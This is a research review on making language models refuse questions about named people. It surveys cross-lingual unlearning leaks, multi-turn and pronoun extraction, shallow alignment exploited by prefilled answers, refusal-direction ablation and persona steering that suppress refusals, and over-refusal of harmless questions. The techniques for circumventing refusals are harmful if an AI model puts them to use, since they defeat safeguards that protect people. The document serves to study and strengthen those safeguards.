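In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the TOFU authors in English, then applied four unlearning methods to two of them. When they asked 40 questions about these two authors in seven other languages, only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) revealed a forgotten fact by their measure. With English prompts designed to elicit the facts, the rate was between 72.8% and 84.3%, depending on the method. The untreated model's rate on the English prompts was 87.5%, so the suppression scores for those prompts were only 0.04 to 0.17.

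All three studies use TOFU's invented authors, so the choice of subjects does not explain the disagreement. The language in which the models were taught the facts probably explains much of it. Skow and colleagues used the same Llama model and found that teaching it facts in one language raised the probability of a correct answer in that language by 0.76. The average gain was 0.03 when both the question and the answer were in another language. Similarly, Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen the facts in English, and it scored 93 in English but 10 to 15 in the other four languages. Gupta and colleagues' model may have answered few Hindi questions correctly even before the unlearning. They do not report its score on translated questions before unlearning, so there is no way to calculate a suppression score.

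A model that cannot give an answer in Hindi may still give it in English. Translating only the question still left the Llama model with an average gain of 0.45. Xiang and colleagues found that asking the English-taught Qwen to reply in English raised its score on questions in other languages by 27 to 61 points. So a low leak rate for Hindi answers does not mean Hindi questions are safe if the chatbot might reply in English.

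The scoring also differed. For the translated questions, Gupta and colleagues counted a leak when the reply's word overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3. Xiang and colleagues found that a similar overlap measure agreed with human judgements only 62% to 68% of the time. Gupta and colleagues describe translating the questions but not the reference answers. If the references stayed in English, a correct reply in Arabic would share almost no words with them. The leak rates by language are consistent with this, at 10% for German, 5% for Spanish, 2.5% for Chinese, and zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The German rate was exactly 10% for all four unlearning methods, which suggests that the leaks came from the same few questions under every method.

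Another model scored the replies to the English prompts, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The software reworded prompts that failed and tried again, so each question had more than one chance to produce a leak. When a researcher checked ten replies without seeing the scores, three of the automatic decisions were wrong. Two of these counted an invented answer as a leak. One of those answers gave the wrong professions for an author's parents and still scored 0.739. The English leak rate therefore includes some false answers.

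The 2.95% figure is best read as applying to people who appear in a model's training data only in English, which may include a small-town mayor. For a politician who appears in the news in many languages, the results for models trained in all five languages are probably a better guide.

### Training in more languages

Both multilingual studies tried to fix this by training the refusal in several languages. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, training Qwen to refuse in all five languages raised every suppression score to at least 0.99 and lowered performance on questions about other authors by about 1 point. Training in languages with different scripts also improved suppression in the languages left out. After training in English, German and Turkish, the scores were 0.65 for Russian and 0.58 for Chinese. After training in English, Russian and Chinese, they were 0.88 for German and 0.82 for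 Turkish. These figures vary by up to about 20 points either way depending on the choice of authors.

Skow and colleagues faced a larger trade-off. The table shows averages across nine models that had learned the facts in six languages. A reply counts as a full leak if an automated judge finds that it gives away every part of the forgotten answer.

| Languages used for unlearning | Full leaks | Gibberish |
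|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% |
| Best three of the six | 19.6% | 12.9% |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% |

The difference in side effects may be due to the training target. Xiang and colleagues trained the model to refuse instead of giving its old answer, whereas SimNPO only makes the old answer less likely. Skow and colleagues also removed 20 authors at once instead of two. For a developer with a list of names, training the model to refuse in several languages looks more promising than making its old answers less likely in all those languages.

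The "best three" languages in the table were chosen with hindsight. Skow and colleagues developed COVER to choose languages in advance. It compares the model's activations for translations of harmless questions and picks the languages that seem to cover the others best. On two new sets of authors, its choices left 7.8% to 27.3% less knowledge in the other languages than the average choice did. The effect on the models' replies was smaller. Across the three models, full leaks fell from 27–29% with comparison sets of languages to 25–26% with COVER's. On real news documents with human translations, its choices left at most 6.1% less knowledge.

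A name block needs no training, because the developer can list the transliterations, but a name may have several plausible ones. A Russian writer might spell the mayor's surname "Велбрик" or "Вельбрик", and a list with only one would miss the other.

### How general refusals vary by language

Refusals of dangerous requests also weaken in some languages, even when they share English's alphabet. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, put 1,400 harmful requests to Llama models in each of 12 European languages, all written in the Latin alphabet. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 0.60% of the requests in English, 2.25% in Polish, 33.65% in Slovenian and 34.55% in Latvian. The 70-billion-parameter version was much more consistent, with 3.29% in English and at most 7.43% in the other languages.

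Other developers had removed the refusals from versions of both models. The researchers then trained these versions to refuse again. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers. The first group of languages is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the second is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Model | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
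| 8B, as released | 2.02% | 18.49% |
| 8B, refusals removed | 59.77% | 58.99% |
| 8B, retrained in English | 1.76% | 3.29% |
| 8B, retrained in all 12 languages | 1.06% | 5.98% |
| 70B, as released | 1.61% | 4.42% |
| 70B, refusals removed | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| 70B, retrained in English | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| 70B, retrained in all 12 languages | 0.17% | 0.77% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. Their results support this for the larger model, which gave harmful answers to 19.80% of Slovenian requests after English training but 1.47% after training in all 12 languages. For the smaller model, English training worked slightly better overall than training in all 12 languages, with about a twelfth as many examples. For both models, a few thousand English examples removed most of the harmful answers in languages not used in that training.

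A refusal about a person might carry over to other languages less easily than a refusal of dangerous requests. A model can learn a broad category from many examples of dangerous requests, but a refusal about Nora Velbrick has to pick out one person. In Russian, the model must also connect "Нора Велбрик" with the English name, which may never have appeared in Cyrillic in its training data. However, while a model can explain in many languages how dangerous things work, it may have learned about Velbrick only in English, so a failed refusal in Latvian could produce an invented answer instead of a leak. The rates for harmful requests show that refusals can depend on language, but they therefore cannot predict how often a refusal about a listed person would fail.

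Refusals can also reduce helpfulness on harmless questions more in some languages than in others. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four large models with versions that had the refusals removed. They used harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and had a third model judge which answer was more helpful. For most combinations of model and non-English language, the version without refusals won more often than it did in English. Users of those languages lost more helpfulness to safety training, and in many cases also got weaker protection from harmful answers.

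Refusals explained only part of the loss. On the hardest of the three question sets, the loss closely tracked the rate of mistaken refusals. On the other two, the models' refusal rates hardly differed, but the safety-trained version gave less practical or less complete answers. Qwen3's loss was small in some languages because its safeguards often didn't activate in those languages at all. A developer who checks a name list in Arabic only by counting refusals could therefore miss both problems. The model might give incomplete or impractical answers about Velbrick's brother without refusing, or it might never refuse because it doesn't recognise the name. Yoon and colleagues did not test questions about listed people, so it is unknown whether this happens with names.

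### Role-play

Role-play prompts give the model a persona but usually leave the question and the person's name unchanged. In Gupta and colleagues' English tests, they brought out forgotten facts about the invented authors 80.0% of the time, averaged over the four unlearning methods. Prompts that simply asked for the answer had the same average.

| Method | Role-play | Direct request |
|---|---|---|
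| NPO | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| SimNPO | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| AltPO | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| RMU | 87.5% | 82.5% |

AltPO trains the model to give plausible alternatives to its old answers. Each rate is based on 40 questions, so a 2.5-point difference is a single question, and the persona made no clear difference. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that role-play was not among the more effective alterations. Jin and colleagues found multiple-choice prompts among the most effective, but those prompts had the lowest rates here, at 45% to 70%. The scoring may explain this discrepancy, since a reply that only picks an option can reveal the fact without resembling the full reference answer.

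None of the four methods trains the model to refuse, so the persona had no refusal to override. These results provide little evidence about a model that refuses because of an instruction in its system prompt. Such a model could behave quite differently, because a role in the user's message competes directly with that instruction.

If someone asks for a short story in which the mayor of Tarn Hollow goes on trial, the model might invent the theft from the library fund without recalling anything about Velbrick. When measuring the recovery rate, this would count as a success for the refusal if the details did not match the stored facts. But if someone copied the story without the request, it could do the same damage as a false biography. A role-play test of name-triggered refusals would need to count stored facts, inventions about the real person, and refusals separately.

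### Facts collected over several turns

A user can also collect information piece by piece over several messages. Someone might ask who held office in Tarn Hollow, then which local officials faced charges, then what sentence followed. Each question is ordinary, and only the combination concerns Velbrick's supposed crime. The closest measurement is Mahmood and colleagues' multi-turn score of 0.44, though it also reflects the missing name. Gupta and colleagues leave multi-turn questions to future work.

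Even a fairly strong refusal can fail over a long conversation, simply because the user has more chances. If a refusal lets through 13% of questions, and each question succeeds or fails independently, the chance of at least one answer in *n* questions is:

1 − 0.87ⁿ

For five questions that is about 50%, but the outcomes would not be independent. A model that has refused twice may be more likely to refuse again, because those refusals are part of its input. A partial answer could have the opposite effect by supplying a detail that makes the next question easier to answer. A fair test would apply Peleg and colleagues' strict standard to the whole conversation.

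In a multi-turn conversation, much depends on where the developer puts the refusal. The name block in ChatGPT ended the chat as soon as a listed name appeared. A classifier that reads only the latest message might not flag any of a series of questions that together point to one person. One that reads the whole conversation could detect the connection, but it might also refuse an innocent user who asks about a town's budget after mentioning its mayor.

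### A name followed by "she"

Suppose a user names Velbrick once, gets a reply, and then asks "What was she convicted of?" The model can easily work out who "she" is, because the name is still in the text it reads, but the earlier name may not trigger the refusal. Liu and colleagues trained their refusals on separate questions, most of which would have contained the person's name, so the training included no examples in which the name is in one message and the question to refuse is in the next.

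If the refusal covers everything about the person, the first message, which names them, should already trigger it. Using a pronoun later then matters only if the model answers that first message anyway or becomes less strict as the conversation continues. The risk is greater when the refusal covers a single false claim, as Volokh proposed. The model should then answer a first question about Velbrick's road budget but refuse a later one about her conviction, even though the later question doesn't name her.

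Researchers could use pairs of conversations to test whether a refusal still works when a pronoun replaces the person's name. Both conversations would begin with the same permitted question, which names the person. One would then continue with the name and the other with a pronoun. The researchers would run both on the model with and without the refusal. The difference between the two conversations' suppression scores would show how much the refusal depends on a nearby name. Adding unrelated messages between the name and the pronoun would show whether distance weakens the refusal.

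The test should include more than one language. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so the model has less information about who is meant when a conversation mentions several people. Spanish speakers often omit the subject. "¿Por qué fue a la cárcel?" can mean "Why did she go to prison?", but it contains neither the mayor's name nor a pronoun that could trigger a refusal.

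## Why refusals depend on the first words of the answer

The tests so far have varied what the user asks, but a refusal can also depend on how far the model has got with its answer. The evidence comes mostly from work on dangerous requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024, final version 2025) that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call "shallow safety alignment".

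### Comparing two models token by token

Safety-trained models tend to refuse in stock phrases. When Qi and colleagues put 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

To see how far the training reached beyond such phrases, the researchers compared each chat model with its base model, the version without safety training:

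1. They obtained a harmful answer to each request from a version of GPT-3.5 without working safeguards.
2. They gave both models the request and the part of that answer before a given token.
3. Each model assigned a probability to every possible next token, and the researchers calculated how much the two sets of probabilities differed.
4. They repeated this at each position in the answer.

They measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

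D = Σ P(v) · ln(P(v) / Q(v))

The sum runs over all tokens *v*. P is the safety-trained model's probability for *v*, and Q is the base model's. D is 0 if the two models give every token the same probability.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "Sorry" and "First". At the start of the answer, the safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90. Then D = 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90), or about 1.99. If, at the twentieth token, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40 for one model and 0.55 and 0.45 for the other, D is only about 0.005.

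For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the safety-trained model and the base model was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did. Because divergence measures how far two models differ but not which is safer, the researchers also tested what the models wrote.

### Giving a base model a refusal to continue

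If safety depends mostly on the first words of an answer, a base model should look safer when its answer starts with a refusal. Qi and colleagues supplied the first words and let the base models continue. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
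| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting each response with a five-word refusal removed nearly all the harmful answers from base models, which have no safety training. These models have learned from ordinary writing that people who start by refusing rarely go on to comply. An answer that begins without a refusal likewise tends to continue without one.

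### Why training favours the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the examples a model learns from. People who write example answers for training don't begin with harmful instructions and then apologise. When a model learns from ratings of its own answers, it soon opens every reply to a dangerous request with a refusal, so the ratings hardly ever penalise it for continuing a harmful answer. In the extreme case, a model could give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 and every later token a probability of 1. The product of these numbers, which is the probability of the whole answer, is 0, so the training would appear to have worked.

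*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on how training adjusts the weights. The usual method pushes up the correct token's raw score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If p is 0.01 for the first word of a refusal, the strength is 0.99. If the base model already predicts a later word with probability 0.99, the strength is 0.01, and training hardly changes anything there.

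Their proof assumes that p approaches 1 as the answer goes on. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found that p rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5, which leaves half the push from training. The mechanism can therefore explain why training favours the start of the answer, but probably not why it changes the later tokens so little.

Another experiment by Qi and colleagues tests the importance of the opening more directly. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, a harmless task, raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. When the researchers strongly penalised changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens and only weakly penalised later changes, the rate rose to just 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. Fine-tuning barely reduced Gemma's safety, even without the penalty.

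### Training a model to refuse later

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose training the model on answers that turn into refusals midway. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse from the start. The rest of the time, they gave it between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to refuse from there. They also trained it to keep its original answers to harmless requests.

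The table shows harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training, under several kinds of pressure.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already 5 tokens into complying | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already 40 tokens into complying | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for choosing tokens at random | 54.9% | 11.3% |

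The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on five other benchmarks changed by less than 1.5 points. The optimised text still worked fairly often. Co-author Prateek Mittal says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient.

The effect also fades later in an answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) looked for stock refusal phrases in models' output after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Gemma 2 refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of requests, while a version trained on late refusals refused between 47% and 61% of the time. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, fell below 25% after only 100 tokens. Training on late refusals thus seems to protect more of the answer, but not all of it.

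Changing the order of training can also help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged training with a standard method on three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, staged training suppressed unsafe text more strongly, with an average score of 9.0 against 3.3 for the standard method. Unlike the divergence, this score tracks unsafe text specifically.

### Replications and objections

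*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports the same decline for a newer model, Llama 3. However, the tokens that the base model still favoured were mostly punctuation and formatting, so a difference between two models at a given position may have little to do with safety. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

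*FalseReject* (2025) repeats the measurement on models trained with examples of structured reasoning about risky-sounding requests. These models still diverged strongly from the base model after the first five tokens, much more than the official chat versions did. Shallow refusals therefore seem to result from common training data and not from an unavoidable property of language models.

The opening of an answer appears to matter even in diffusion language models, which fill in the text over several passes instead of strictly from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) treats the first eight passes and the first eight positions as the sensitive region in two such models.

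Lyu and colleagues object that protecting a longer opening would not be enough, because a model can switch from refusing to complying long after the refusal began. They argue that developers should train models to return to a refusal from any point in the answer.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) instead attributes shallow refusals to a narrow signal of harm that triggers them, separate from most of what the model has learned about right and wrong. The evidence from intervening on activations comes from one model, OLMo-3, and Llama-3.1 is an exception. This explanation and Qi and colleagues' could both be right, since one concerns what triggers a refusal and the other concerns when it happens. Questions about listed people rarely contain this harm signal, so a developer has to train a new trigger.

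### Models that reason before answering

The Llama and Gemma models in Qi and colleagues' experiments started answering immediately. Many newer models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, so a refusal can begin at more points.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They generated five chains of thought for each request and five answers from each chain. In all four models, whether the model refused the same request varied much less within a chain than between chains, so the reasoning affects whether the model refuses.

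The researchers then looked at the 32 requests for which the choice of reasoning chain mattered most. They cut each chain after successive sentences and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually.

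OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to reason about its safety policies, whereas the Llama model only copied another model's reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest this difference in training as a possible cause but note that the models also differ in size. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* likewise reports that arguments in either direction could reverse GPT-OSS's decision.

In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request and then a decision before it replies. The effect of the training was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision, and changing the decision changed how safe the reply was. The model still commits at a particular point, but after examining the request.

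Reasoning before the reply could help with indirect references. If the model works out there that "the mayor of Tarn Hollow" is Nora Velbrick, her name could trigger a trained refusal. The closest evidence is from *R-TOFU* (2025), which compares ways of training a reasoning model to say it doesn't know about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. Training on reasoning that led plausibly to uncertainty scored 0.60 on average, compared with 0.56 for changing only the final answer and 0.48 for a flat refusal inside the reasoning. These averages reward both forgetting and retained ability, so they are not refusal rates.

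### What this could mean for a person's name

Qi and colleagues studied dangerous requests, so applying these findings to listed people is an inference. But the training examples are similar. Xiang and colleagues drew their refusals from a pool of 100 short variations on "I don't know", so that the model would not overfit to a single phrase. All of them still come at the start of an answer. Liu and colleagues' template puts the person's name last, after the refusal wording. Such examples do not train a model to stop partway through an answer when a listed person comes up.

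A model may learn little of a refusal beyond its first word, as one answer published by Peleg and colleagues shows. They used the JensUn method to train a Llama model to say "No idea" when asked about Britney Spears's legal guardianship. When asked about her crisis in 2007, the model began its answer with "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani". It produced the "No" of the refusal but continued it as the name of a rock band.

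The same account could explain why Jin and colleagues' refusal tuning mostly failed on unfinished sentences, since an apology doesn't fit where the missing words should go. But the lack of such prompts in the training may be enough to explain the failure. *RULE* (2025) adds fill-in-the-blank prompts to the refusal training for the same benchmark, on the grounds that they resemble the text from which the model first learned the facts. If a model trained this way refuses unfinished sentences as reliably as questions, the lack of such prompts was probably the main cause of the earlier failure.

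The most worrying case for a name-triggered refusal is an answer that mentions the person late. Suppose someone asks for a history of Tarn Hollow's library, and the answer covers the building and its founders before reaching Velbrick in the fourth paragraph. Unlike a dangerous request, this question gives the model no reason to refuse, and neither do the first three paragraphs. By the time her name appears, the model is well into an ordinary answer and could go on to include the invented theft.

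The weakness should be smaller for training that does not depend on an apology, such as NPO or Mahmood and colleagues' penalty on the tokens of a person's name. Either method could in principle work in the middle of a paragraph, though the answer might still be false.

Unlearning researchers also use "shallow" in other senses. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), it describes unlearning that hides knowledge without removing it. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls forgetting superficial when it affects one phrasing but not another. A model could reliably refuse in the fourth paragraph of an answer and still be shallow in both senses.

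### Checking at the start or throughout

A name block on the output, like ChatGPT's, does not have this weakness, because it compares every word with the list. It would catch "Nora Velbrick" in the fourth paragraph as easily as in the first. But checking every word also makes collateral refusals more likely.

Developers can also build checks that run throughout an answer and respond to its meaning. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) trains a model to produce a special warning token when its answer becomes harmful. The training inserts the token at random positions in harmful answers, so the model learns to give the warning at any point, not just at the beginning.

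Without changing the model's weights, Zhang and colleagues use software that periodically interrupts an answer, for example every 100 tokens, to insert the marker that normally opens a model's answer and check whether the model would now refuse. Another version applies a simple classifier to the model's activations at the inserted marker. It stopped nearly 100% of harmful answers, even 2,500 tokens in, and rarely interrupted harmless ones.

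Neither method would protect Velbrick in its current form, because both look for dangerous content and a sentence about a mayor's conviction isn't dangerous. A developer would have to train them to recognise the listed people. The interval between checks also matters more for names, because the harmful text is shorter. Instructions for making a weapon may run to thousands of tokens, but a claim that she stole from the library fund takes about a dozen and could easily fall between two checks.

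### Testing the idea on names

Researchers could settle much of this by repeating Qi and colleagues' comparison on a model trained to refuse questions about a list of people. They would write answers about each listed person in which the name first appears at, say, token 1, 50 or 200, with matching answers about unlisted people. They would then measure the divergence between the model before and after refusal training at every token position. If the refusal depends on the opening, the divergence should be high in the first few tokens and low around a name that appears later. If it depends on the person, the divergence should peak again just after a listed person's name, but not after an unlisted person's.

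*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) already has a way to separate a token's effect from that of its position in safety training. It takes the average divergence at each frequent token and subtracts the average for the positions where that token occurs. If the divergence averaged 0.9 at "Velbrick" and 0.2 at those positions, the remaining 0.7 would be attributed to the name. Since divergence doesn't show whether a change makes refusal more or less likely, the researchers would also need to let the model continue from each point and check what it writes.

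No published study appears to have examined how refusals about named people depend on the first words of the answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) examines the first token that unlearned models predict, but only on multiple-choice biology questions. It also describes "I don't know" training as shallow. When a model already unlearned with RMU was given that training, its refusals stayed consistent over several turns only about 40% of the time.

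Peleg and colleagues come closest to testing the remedy with JensUn++, which suppressed far fewer facts when they left out the training on refusing partway through an answer. This result supports training on late refusals. However, the score counts facts recovered from separate questions, so it does not show whether the model would stop when a listed person first appears in the middle of a longer answer.

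## Refusal directions and how models recognise a person

To refuse a request because of the person it concerns, a model has to identify that person from the text, and the identification then has to trigger a refusal. Most tests of name-triggered refusals check only the final reply, so a failure could come from either step. Researchers who study activations have examined the two steps separately. They have mostly used dangerous requests to study refusal, and ordinary questions about famous and obscure names to study recognition.

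### A direction for refusing

The best-known account of the refusing step comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged a model's activations over each set, and subtracted:

r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

They did this at every layer for each token that the chat format adds after the user's message. They then tested the resulting candidates on another 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that was best at both causing and preventing refusals while changing little else.

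Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful average is (5, 4) and the harmless average is (2, 0). Then r, the difference between them, is (3, 4), which has length 5. An activation's score measures how far it lies along r, and is found by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in r, adding the products and dividing by 5. The harmful average scores (15 + 16) / 5 = 6.2 and the harmless average scores 6 / 5 = 1.2. A harmless request at (2, 1) scores 2.0. Adding r moves it to (5, 5), which scores 7.0, so to the later layers it looks more harmful than the average harmful request. Suppressing the direction gives every request a score of 0, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell requests apart.

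Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Suppressing the refusal direction made them refuse less and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The added direction had caused the refusal, so the stated reason was made up to fit it, much like ChatGPT's explanations of the David Mayer error.

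These interventions show that the direction controls refusing and doesn't merely accompany harmful requests, but they don't show that a refusal about a listed person uses it. Asking what Nora Velbrick was convicted of is harmless, so the question should score low on the direction unless refusal training has connected her to it. In one published example that does involve a person, Llama 3 8B refused to write an article accusing a US president of heroin addiction. But the request called the article defamatory and didn't name the president, so the model could refuse without identifying a particular president.

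### More than one direction

A search that keeps the best direction cannot show that there is only one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for whole sets of directions that control refusal. Each set is a cone, built from a few basis directions at right angles to each other:

direction = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with every λ at least 0

If the basis is (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone contains (3, 4) but not (−1, 2). The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and checked whether suppressing them made the model answer harmful requests. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A developer therefore can't assume that a refusal about a person and a refusal about a weapon use the same direction, even within one model.

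Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, follow earlier work by Lee, Breck and Arditi in dividing refusal into three stages. The model detects harmful content in the request, this detection feeds the refusal direction, and the late layers turn the result into words. If detection and refusal are separate, training could in principle connect a different detector, such as one for a listed person, to the same direction. The narrow harm signal described in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also suggests that detection is separate from refusal.

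Some evidence suggests that the refusal step is shared across languages. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2025 paper, *The Refusal Direction is Universal Across Languages*. According to the post, refusal directions were parallel across languages, but the model's representations of non-English content were less clearly separated. If that is right, when a refusal fails in another language, the refusal direction is still present but the prompt activates it too weakly.

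The same explanation may not account for why English refusals about invented authors carried over so poorly to Russian and Chinese. The changes that Xiang and colleagues found in the last layers suggest that the failure occurs at the end of the process rather than at the trigger. Refusals about listed people and refusals of dangerous requests may therefore fail at different stages.

### Separating political refusals from safety refusals

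If all refusals used one direction, weakening one kind would weaken the rest. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) at Multiverse Computing tested something close to this on Qwen models, which decline many questions about Chinese politics. For each training question, a second model classified five answers as refusals or non-refusals. It counted changes of subject and replies that repeat the government's position as refusals, as well as apologies.

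They used these judgements to compute a direction in the model's activations that separates political questions the model refuses from those it answers, then pushed the activations away from refusal. The table shows refusal rates on 340 questions about Chinese politics and on 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Political, before | Political, after | Harmful, before | Harmful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
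| 80 billion parameters, reasoning | 92.35% | 23.82% | 99% | 99% |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 81.47% | 34.71% | 98% | 78% |
| 4 billion, no reasoning | 89.12% | 32.65% | 99% | 55% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues removed most political refusals from the large model while leaving safety refusals intact, but in the small models both kinds decreased together. They suggest that a large model represents different kinds of refusal separately, while a small one combines them.

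Size is probably only part of the explanation. The figure for the large model is the best of eight combinations of training data and formula. When the direction was calculated as a plain difference of averages, using questions centred on China, the same model's refusals of harmful requests fell to 81%. The separation exists in the large model, but a crude estimate of the direction can miss it.

A vector can be spread over thousands of numbers and still be one direction, just as (3, 4) in the earlier example uses both of its numbers and is one direction. The researchers also argue that refusal cannot be a single direction, because the ten largest numbers in their vector make up only 1.9% of its total magnitude, but this figure is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' claim that it is. The evidence from cones and from the large model's two kinds of refusal is a better reason to doubt that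 claim.

The reverse experiment is more relevant to name-triggered refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues pushed the large model towards refusing and measured the effect on questions about politics around the world, including one on whether the EU would be better off without Ursula von der Leyen. The model normally refused 25% of these questions. They could raise this to nearly 50% with minimal effect on general questions, and to 72% with a modest effect. When they pushed hard enough to reach 100%, the model refused most general questions too.

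That is collateral refusal on a large scale, caused by applying the push to every question, whatever its subject. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest adding a gate so that the push acts only when the activations match a chosen pattern. A developer with a list of people would need a gate with a pattern for each person, and the refusals would be only as accurate as the gate. Mahmood and colleagues' capsule has such a gate, but the capsule reduces what the model reveals and doesn't push it towards refusing.

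### A persona can interfere after the decision

Even when the refusal signal is present, something later in the network can stop it from affecting the reply. Zhong and Li computed a "compliant persona" direction from the difference between instructions to be compliant and instructions to be the opposite. They added this direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and gave each model 313 harmful requests.

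| Intervention | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts late, affecting whether the model expresses a refusal that earlier layers have already computed. The persona does not simply cancel the refusal, because the two directions are not opposites.

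The most striking recovery, from 1.6% to 96.8%, is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers added the persona at layer 20 and removed it in the same layer, which mostly undoes the intervention. The result at layer 22 is more informative, since the persona had two layers in which to take effect and removing a random direction there had no effect. The persona could not influence any layer before layer 20, where it was added, so the experiment could only place the effect late in the model. In Llama, most of the lost refusals did not become useful answers, and Zhong and Li classed 56.2% of all its replies under the persona as degenerate text.

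None of this shows that role-play would get past a refusal about a listed person, because asking a chatbot to act as a historian changes its activations far less directly than adding a vector to them. But if such a refusal does fail under role-play, the result suggests that the model may still have recognised Velbrick and formed a signal to refuse, which the persona then blocked.

### Names a model knows

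Separate research on how models recognise a name began with the question of why models make things up. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs in the activations that a model has or lacks facts about a name. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked two Gemma 2 models about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers dropped the cases in between.

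They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature is a direction that often has a recognisable meaning. For each one, they calculated a separation score on the last token of the name:

separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

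A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Ferrando and colleagues judged each feature by its lowest score among the four types, to find features that apply to names in general. In the smaller Gemma model, the scores peaked around layer 9. The best "known" feature was active on LeBron James and San Francisco, and the best "unknown" feature was active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

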